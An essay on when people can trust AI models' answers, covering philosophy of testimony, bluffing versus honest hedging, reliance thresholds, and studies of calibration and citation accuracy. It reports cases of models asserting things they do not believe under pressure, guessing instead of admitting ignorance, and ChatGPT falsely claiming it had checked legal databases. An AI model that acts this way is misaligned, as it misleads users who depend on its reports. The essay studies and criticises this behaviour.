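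A speaker's benevolence can be useful or harmful. A benevolent clerk may mention a late bus that the traveller hadn't thought to ask about. But Suze, the friend who praised Jeremy's flawed music, was a bad judge of it *because* she wanted him to be happy. When a listener needs an accurate answer, benevolence helps only if it doesn't affect what the speaker believes or how firmly she says it.

Neither list has a separate entry for knowing one's own limits. This is a kind of competence, but a speaker can have it without knowing anything about the subject. A bluffer, for example, is aware of not knowing the answer.

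| Speaker | Straight about what he knows? | Good source on trains? | Judges his own knowledge well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who has checked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liar | No | Could be | Yes |
| Bluffer | No | No | Yes |
| Overconfident friend | Yes | No | No |
| Clerk who hedges everything | Yes, as far as he can tell | Yes | No |

O'Neill also asks how someone can show that he deserves trust. Her example is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to her, and this gives her good evidence that it stands behind what it sells. A rail company could do the same by paying for a taxi whenever its chatbot gave a wrong time. The offer would be evidence that the company expected few errors overall, but it would not help a traveller tell which answers were wrong.

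### What entitles a hearer to believe

Philosophers of testimony ask why a speaker's word gives a hearer any reason to believe it. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) compares the main answers and considers whether any of them applies to machines.

Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs reasons other than testimony to think the speaker reliable, such as her own observations or past experience. She must also have no evidence that the claim is false. The same standard applies to machines. If the traveller has checked the model's times against the departures board for a month, she has the same kind of reason to believe the model as she would have to believe a clerk. The usual objection is that this standard is too demanding, since people believe many speakers whose reliability they have never checked.

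Non-reductionists reply that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it. Whether she may also believe a machine by default depends on what justifies this trust. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe each other. If default trust depends on people's tendency to tell the truth, the traveller can't simply extend it to a model, which training may have given a tendency to guess. She could point out that the model is usually right, but that is the sort of reason reductionists ask for.

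On the assurance view, a speaker's vouching for a claim itself gives the hearer a reason to believe it. This reason is supposed to come from the relation between the two people, not from evidence. The view explains well why the traveller could feel wronged by the bluffer and not by a stopped clock. It explains less well why she should expect an answer to be true, because the bluffer gives her the same assurance as the clerk who has checked. The view could apply to a language model only if the model can itself give assurances, or if a company gives them through it.

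Paul Faulkner has tried to connect assurance with evidence. He distinguishes predictive trust, which is depending on something and expecting it to perform, from affective trust, in which the hearer expects the speaker to be moved by her dependence on him. Social norms support that expectation, because a speaker who betrays it loses his good name. In Álvarez and Espinosa's reconstruction, a hearer who trusts a speaker under such norms has evidence that his claim is true. Predictive trust can extend to a thermometer or a model, but affective trust is harder to extend to them. A model might answer more carefully when a traveller types that she must get home tonight, but this shows only that her words affected its output.

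Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that people can rely on machines but can't trust them, partly because of Bernard Williams's 1973 argument that a machine cannot be insincere. Williams held that if a machine's output differs from what its internal state would normally produce, that is "merely a case of breakdown". This was a fair description of machines in 1973, but the models that Ren and colleagues put under pressure often stated the opposite of what they answered when asked neutrally, and nothing had broken down. Whether or not that is insincerity, a hearer now has to allow for such statements.

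### Quasi-trust, and whether only persons can be honest

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who compared human and computerised airport announcements, use in-between terms for such cases. A machine's output is quasi-testimony if it works like testimony for the hearer but lacks some of testimony's essential features, such as a speaker who can be morally blamed for it. Quasi-trust is the matching attitude, in which the hearer depends on the machine much as she would on a speaker, but without some of what trust in a person involves. The terms fit the traveller's situation, since she asks a question and gets an answer in words but may have nobody to blame. Álvarez and Espinosa object that "quasi-testimony" is the wrong theoretical term for what generative AI produces, because testimony makes sense only within human social norms. They do accept that audiences may take the output as testimony.

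Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, uses a distinction between an informant, whom people question and hold to standards, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. People check whether a thermometer is well calibrated, not whether it is honest. Yet they argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated when the chatbots are evasive. Petruzella takes this to mean that people already treat chatbots as informants. This description seems right, but people could still be wrong to believe a chatbot they treat this way.

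*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis in social epistemology, suggests leaving the concept of testimony as it is. Testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. The thesis proposes reasoning about these systems *as if* they were human testifiers, as scientists use one thing as a model for another. It draws on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who distinguished the known similarities between a model and its subject, the known differences, and the features that nobody has yet compared. Before using this method, a hearer should check whether the system, like a good human testifier, makes assertions only when it has grounds for them.

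Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define honesty in terms of reasons for trust, and they agree with Holton that trusting someone is one way of treating him as a person. They conclude that "honest" and "dishonest" apply only to things that it is appropriate to treat as persons. They take no position on whether an AI system could ever meet this condition, but they think developers have to be consistent about it. Anthropic can coherently aim to make Claude honest, because it writes about Claude much as one would write about a person. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI" that is safe because it has no agency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that such a system could not be honest, since a person must at least be an agent, and that its designers should aim for reliability instead, as the makers of a calculator do.

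The argument is sound if honesty is tied to trust in this way, though Bengio's team could reply that by "honest" they mean only that the system reports its own estimates faithfully. The choice of word matters less than the difference between misreporting an estimate and having a wrong one, which exists even in a tool. Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants whose claims about products changed far more than the beliefs the researchers measured. An assistant like that needs a different repair from one whose estimates are wrong. A hearer can therefore use something like the distinction between integrity and competence even if no machine is a person, but she has no reason to feel betrayed.

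### When speaking is evidence of knowing

Baier observes that when we ask strangers for directions, we trust them not to misdirect us, "or to tell us so if they do not know". The second expectation makes a stranger's answer much more useful, because if he would have admitted ignorance, the directions he gives suggest that he knows the way. The following argument applies this to speakers who answer whether or not they know.

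1. A speaker with integrity makes a flat claim only if she takes herself to know it. Otherwise she hedges or says that she doesn't know.
2. A speaker who judges her own knowledge well seldom takes herself to know something that she doesn't.
3. So when a speaker has both qualities, her making a flat claim is evidence that she knows it.
4. Some speakers make flat claims as readily when they don't know as when they do.
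5. When such a speaker makes a flat claim, this is no evidence that the speaker knows it.
6. So good intentions, whether the speaker's own or those of the people who built it, do not vouch for the particular claim. The hearer needs some other reason to believe it.

Suppose that of 100 bystanders the traveller might ask, 30 know when the last train leaves. If all 100 are honest, perhaps 27 of the 30 will state the time, while 3 are too cautious to. Of the 70 who don't know, 66 will say so or hedge, and 4 will give a wrong time because they mistakenly think they know. If she asked everyone, she would hear 31 flat answers, 27 of them from people who know. The table compares this with two other crowds in which the same 30 people know the time.

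| What the bystanders do | Flat answers from those who know | Flat answers from those who don't | Share from people who know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest, and most judge their own knowledge well | 27 | 4 | 87% |
| The same, except that 20 who don't know bluff | 27 | 24 | 53% |
| Everyone states a time | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often people make flat claims when they know than when they don't. In the honest crowd the rates are 27 in 30 and 4 in 70, so someone who knows is nearly 16 times as likely to give a flat answer as someone who doesn't. The odds that a bystander knows start at 30 to 70, and multiplying them by that ratio gives 27 to 4. In the last crowd both rates are 100 per cent, so the ratio is 1 and a flat answer doesn't change the odds.

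The last row could occur without any bad will. All 100 people might be kind and feel that a traveller deserves an answer. The row would look the same if a conscientious developer had trained a model to be helpful and the training had taught it to always give a time.

The first premise does not depend on the knowledge norm. Someone who thinks good grounds are enough for assertion can replace "knows" with "has good grounds" throughout without affecting the argument. The second premise fails for Hawley's nice people who overestimate what they know, and for Orelia, who sincerely passed on what a worthless oracle had told her. Their unhedged claims are good evidence of what they believe but poor evidence that they know it. So for both people and machines, integrity without self-knowledge is not enough to make a claim trustworthy.

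The argument also doesn't imply that a speaker who answers everything is usually wrong. A model that almost never gets a capital city wrong is an excellent source on capitals, even if it would never answer "I don't know". But the reason to believe its answer is its competence, and the fact that it answered is no further evidence.

### Bluffers, training and track records

People bluff too, and the more they do, the weaker the evidence a flat answer provides, as the middle row of the table shows. Flat answers from some people, such as a salesman who has an answer to every question, may be no better as evidence than those in the last row. The argument applies to these people just as it does to a model.

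Knowing something about when people bluff usually helps hearers deal with human bluffers. A clerk who makes up train times will face angry passengers the next day, and a colleague may warn others about him. A single exposed bluff also counts against much of what a person says, because it reveals a willingness to pretend. A model's invented train time is weaker evidence about its answers on other subjects, since the model may be accurate about capitals even if it is hopeless about trains. The hearer therefore has to judge models subject by subject and can't sort them into bluffers and honest speakers as she does with people.

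Another objection is that developers can train the missing restraint into a model. Gemini 4 Argon's results on expert questions support this. It gets only about half of the questions right, but of its answers that are either right or wrong, about 96 per cent are right. For Claude Fable 5.2, the corresponding figures are 79 and 87 per cent. Fable knows more, but the fact that Argon has answered is much stronger evidence that the answer is right. Knowledge and restraint can therefore improve separately, and a developer could make a model far more accurate without making it any more selective about what it answers.

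This objection defeats any claim that all language models answer whether or not they know the answer. The fourth premise is only that *some* speakers do, and testing is needed to tell whether a given model is one of them. The traveller also cannot assume that Argon's restraint on expert questions extends to questions about trains.

Restraint that comes from training needs checking for a further reason. Petruzella describes a "credibility trap" for what AI systems report about their inner lives, in which a system trained to express uncertainty may do so because of the training and not because it is really reporting uncertainty. The same doubt applies when a system says "I'm not certain of this" about an answer, but researchers can settle it by comparing how often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong. If the error rates are the same, the hedge is only a verbal habit. No comparable check exists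 for a system's claims about what it feels.

The last objection is that a good overall record may be enough for trust. People rely on an accurate thermometer without asking whether it would give no reading if it could not measure the temperature. Kant's neighbours didn't need a view about his integrity either, because his record on what they wanted to know was so good.

However, an overall record can hide large differences in accuracy between subjects. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, 950 about settled facts and 50 about last trains. If it gets 99.8 per cent of the factual questions right but only 6 per cent of the train questions, it is right about 95 per cent of the time overall. A traveller who applied that figure to its answer about tonight's train would be badly wrong. A clerk with integrity, self-knowledge and the same patchy knowledge would have declined nearly all the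 train questions, so his overall record would mislead her much less. To judge a speaker that answers everything, she needs its record on questions like hers.

Even the right record cannot show a change that has just happened. If Kant had slept in one morning, his neighbours would have had no warning, but a careful clerk who had heard talk of a new timetable would say he was no longer sure.

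## How much to rely on a given claim

Even with a good record of a model's answers about last trains, the traveller has to decide what to do with tonight's answer. She can plan her evening around it, ignore it, or check the departures board first. Her trust is calibrated if she relies more on claims that are more likely to be true.

### The right level of trust, and the right answers to trust

A hearer's trust can be too high or too low on average, and it can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Dora is 70 per cent confident in every answer, so her average confidence is exactly right, but she can't tell which answers are wrong. Emil is 95 per cent confident in each right answer and 75 per cent confident in each wrong one. His average confidence of 89 per cent is much too high, but he ranks every right answer above every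 wrong one.

Which of them does better depends on how sure they need to be. If they act only when they are more than 83 per cent confident, Emil acts on the 70 right answers and Dora on none. If 60 per cent is enough, both act on all 100, including the 30 wrong ones.

### How many of a model's answers are true

Suppose a system answers a share *a* of all questions correctly. Of the rest, it guesses wrongly on a share *h* and declines the others. Its right answers then make up *a* of all the questions and its wrong answers (1 − *a*)*h*, so the proportion of its answers that are true is

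*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*)

Artificial Analysis measured *h* at 0.59 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.04 for Gemini 4 Argon. The two models also differ in accuracy, but assuming an *a* of 0.6 for both isolates the effect of guessing. The higher *h* gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.59), or about 72 per cent, and the lower gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.04), or about 97 per cent. The table adds a subject that a system knows badly and one that it knows well.

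| Share of all questions answered correctly | True answers if *h* = 0.59 | True answers if *h* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 10% | 61% |
| 0.60 | 72% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 99.8% |

A system can reach 97 per cent by knowing a lot or by seldom guessing. The first kind would answer about 98 questions in 100 and the second about 62, but a hearer can rely equally on an answer from either. The top row shows that when a system knows almost nothing about a subject, such as the times of last trains when it has no timetable, even rare guesses make up much of what it says.

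### When to act without checking

How likely an answer needs to be depends on what the traveller stands to gain or lose by acting on it. Suppose that acting on a claim gains her *G* if it is true and costs her *L* if it is false, and that ignoring it brings her nothing. If *p* is the chance that the claim is true, acting on it is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is more than zero when *pG* + *pL* > *L*, so she should rely on the claim only if

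*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Bob valued free hands on a short walk at 1 and a soaking at −5, so the threshold for leaving an umbrella at home is again about 83 per cent. He can act on an answer that is 97 per cent likely to be true, since doing so is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 5 = 0.82, but not on one that is 72 per cent likely to be true.

Now suppose she asks how many painkillers she may take. Relief has a value of 10, and an overdose has a value of −1,000. The threshold is 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent. At 97 per cent, acting on the answer has an expected value of 9.7 − 30 = −20.3, so that probability is too low here, although it was easily high enough for the umbrella.

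Passing the threshold shows only that acting is better than doing nothing. She could also ring a pharmacist. If the effort of calling counts as a loss of 1 and the pharmacist is always right, checking a 97 per cent answer is worth 9.7 − 1 = 8.7. Even at 99.5 per cent, which passes the threshold, checking is worth 8.95 and acting unchecked only 4.95. Checking beats acting unchecked whenever the loss from checking is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, the expected loss from errors. For the dose at 97 per cent, that expected loss is 30, so almost any check is worth making. For the umbrella it is 0.15, so she may reasonably skip the check. Easier checks therefore make more answers usable, even if the answers get no better.

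### How people judge answers

All this requires some idea of *p*, and a user normally has only the text of the answer to judge by. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge from that text. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its default explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to each answer, which the participants couldn't see.

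People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's own probability was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The models' probabilities contained information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

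In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible, because raters prefer detailed explanations. The researchers used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The effect of length depends more on readers than on models, so it is more likely to have lasted.

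Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people eight two-choice questions each, with replies from an invented system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
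|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. People agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones only when Theta gave sources.

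Some explanations contradicted themselves, which is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. One asserted that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Agreement with a wrong answer was 69.7 per cent when its explanation contradicted itself like this and 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. So readers do notice contradictions, though most still accepted the answer.

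The lack of a contradiction is much weaker evidence. All twelve explanations of right answers were internally consistent, but so were nine of the twelve explanations of wrong ones. If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, a consistent explanation raises the chance that it is right only from 50 to 57 per cent.

### Vetting a chatbot like any other source

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, describes five methods people use to decide whether to believe strangers' web pages, and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them to some extent. The examples are from ChatGPT in 2023, but most of the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

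**Authority.** Readers believe established sources and doubt disreputable ones. Magnus thinks that a chatbot can't be an authority, because it has a model of what people write but not of the things they write about. A program trained on chess talk as well as chess games might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. Argon's restraint on expert questions shows that Magnus's claim is too strong to apply to all models. But a reader can't learn much from the developer's name above the chat window, because the same name appears above answers about recipes, case law and train times, while a rail company's name on a timetable applies only to trains.

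**Style.** Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics. Training can give a model a physicist's style whether or not the model gets the physics right, so its style is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is true.

Readers can also check whether a claim is plausible. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The name alone shows that this is wrong. Checking plausibility can therefore still give readers reason to doubt an answer, but passing the check is only weak evidence that the answer is true. If the traveller had seen later departures, she could reject a claim that the last train leaves at 14:10, but 23:40 is no more plausible than dozens of other late-evening times.

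**Testing a source on what one already knows.** If an encyclopedia is right about the parts of a subject that a reader knows, she can usually trust it a little further, since it would be a coincidence if it stopped being reliable exactly where her knowledge ended. With a language model, this may not be a coincidence, because the facts she already knows tend to be the ones people write about most, and models learn those best. For example, ChatGPT gave Magnus good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, but false ones about a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention by its initials. Testing a model on familiar facts will therefore make it look more reliable than it is on the questions she needs to ask.

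Comparing several sources can work very well if the sources are independent. Suppose two sources each give the right train time in 70 per cent of cases and otherwise pick one of 20 wrong times at random. Both will be right in 49 per cent of cases, but they will agree on a wrong time in only 0.3 × 0.3 / 20, or 0.45 per cent, of cases. If they agree, the time is about 99 per cent likely to be right. If the second source only copies the first, the chance stays at 70 per cent.

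Asking the same chatbot again provides little independent confirmation of a claim. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had checked legal databases, although it had no way to do so.

Magnus asks why anyone who plans to consult a traditional source should also consult a chatbot. One good reason is that finding an answer often takes much longer than checking it. If three companies run trains from the station, the traveller may be able to learn from the model which one runs the last train home, and then check one timetable instead of three.

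### Records for each subject

Hearers can't do all of this work themselves. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose that AI systems that gather and spread knowledge should be demonstrably competent and falsifiable, and should behave like an intellectually virtuous person.

Marchal and colleagues want agreed competence thresholds in each domain before developers release a system widely, with experts supervising the tests. A competent system should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It should also update its claims when the world changes, for instance by revising what it says about the views of the Catholic Church if it learns that there is a new pope.

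Published records of this kind would give a hearer the figures she needs for her type of question, but they would take a lot of testing where stakes are high. A model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of giving 298 right answers in a row (0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). Testers therefore need about 300 correct answers without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, which is roughly what the painkiller question requires. If the traveller has checked the model's train times every day for a month and they have all been right, she can rule out only an error rate above about 10 per cent with the same confidence. That would be enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, but far from enough to decide on a dose of painkiller.

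A record can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Magnus points out that developers may adjust a chatbot between visits. If it stops giving an answer that drew public ridicule, it may have improved generally, or the developer may have fixed only that answer. A record is therefore good evidence about the version the testers used, but weaker evidence about its successor. Even within the same version, the answer can change with the wording of the question and what the user typed earlier.

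### Sources that a reader can check

Marchal and colleagues call a system's claims falsifiable if people can see how to prove them wrong. On request, the system should explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would make the conclusion no longer hold. For example, a model could tell the traveller that it got the 23:40 time from the live feed at 21:10, and that the time will be wrong if the operator has posted a change since. She would then know to check for a change.

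The proposal acknowledges two problems. Detailed reasoning is tiring to read, and its presence can make people overconfident, as Theta's explanations did. The reasoning a model writes out may also be a justification composed afterwards rather than a record of how it got the answer. A link to a source avoids the second problem, because whether the page supports the claim doesn't depend on how the model came to make it.

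A link helps only if the page exists, supports the claim and is reliable. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether the web addresses cited by ten models and agents existed. Between 5 and 18 per cent didn't work, depending on the system. Between 3 and 13 per cent had also left no trace in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and so had probably never existed. In a second set of questions, 4.0 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead in mathematics, compared with 17.4 per cent in healthcare.

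Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1 per cent for all three. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent.

The second requirement is much harder to meet. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations, then used another model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but fewer than half supported its claims.

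When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models mix up facts from different pages when they have many to combine. In these tests, a long list of references was a reason for more suspicion, though a reader might take it as a sign of care.

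These figures may make the citations look worse than they are. The method treated a citation at the end of a passage as a citation for every uncited sentence before it, and the judging model counted uncertain cases as unsupported. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements. An unsupported claim can also be true. But a citation that doesn't support the claim gives the reader no reason to believe it, and may mislead her more than no citation would, because it appears to support the claim.

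A checking program that fixes dead links but leaves unsupported claims in place could make readers worse off, because it removes a crude warning that something is wrong. In an earlier part of Kim and colleagues' study, people became less confident in ChatGPT's answers when links failed to open.

Even a page that supports the claim may be a poor source. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the citations of four AI search tools on politics, health and the environment, and found that about 16 per cent of the sources appeared to contain AI-generated text. Such a page may be accurate, but if another model wrote it from the same material, it isn't an independent second source. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, no current benchmark tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

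Readers also have to open the links, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may just have been more careful. Most of them still answered wrongly, although the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

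One way to encourage checking is to make it quicker. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research systems link each key claim to the specific evidence for it and show contradictions between sources instead of hiding them. If a link opened a long page at the sentence that gives the train time, the traveller could check it in seconds. She would still have to judge whether the page was current.

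### Stated confidence

The third property in Marchal and colleagues' proposal covers truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and readiness to revise beliefs. They say that a system that reliably behaves in these ways does the same job as a virtuous person, whatever goes on inside it. The part of this behavior most visible to a hearer is how sure the system says it is.

The words models use to express certainty can be misleading. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer multiple-choice questions in five languages and say how certain they were. When GPT-4o used the strongest kind of wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong about 15 per cent of the time, ranging from 11 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Mandarin. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong 49 per cent of the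 time with such wording.

Readers interpret hedges according to what they are used to. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people difficult trivia questions with only the start of a reply, such as "I think it's…", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, whose speakers hedge routinely, than on its English translation. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but readers' greater willingness to rely on hedged replies cancelled out the benefit. Rathi and colleagues add that people rely even more on answers with no expression of confidence than on strongly worded ones, so a model that leaves out its doubts is trusted at least as much as one that says it is certain.

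Wording that matches a model's confidence can help people judge its answers. Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's own probability. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But matching the wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, even though it helped them recognise doubtful ones. Across those experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is therefore most useful to someone who can look up the correct one.

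Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong, and provided links and a search box to check them. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other three saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words to which the model had given a low probability. Participants' accuracy was between 62 and 66 per cent in every group, with no reliable differences.

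People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who saw no uncertainty. The shading may have been a poor guide, since a model can be uncertain which of two wordings to use without being uncertain about the fact. People who saw a score for each step checked less. They opened links on about 32 per cent of the questions, compared with 56 per cent for those who saw no scores, and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 34. Some seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking.

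That would be a sensible way to save time if the scores were good. In this experiment, the model supplied the step scores itself. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select for good scores, and they note that models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. Displaying uncertainty takes little effort, but it can do harm if it discourages checks that are more reliable than the display.

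Even with a perfectly calibrated score, the hearer must still decide how high it needs to be before relying on the answer. At 97 per cent, the traveller should still ring the pharmacist about the dose. Marchal and colleagues recognise that users may find extra context unhelpful or pedantic, so a developer that wants to please them has a reason to leave out advice to check. A model that could identify the purpose of a question could include that advice in cases like the dose and omit it when giving the weather.
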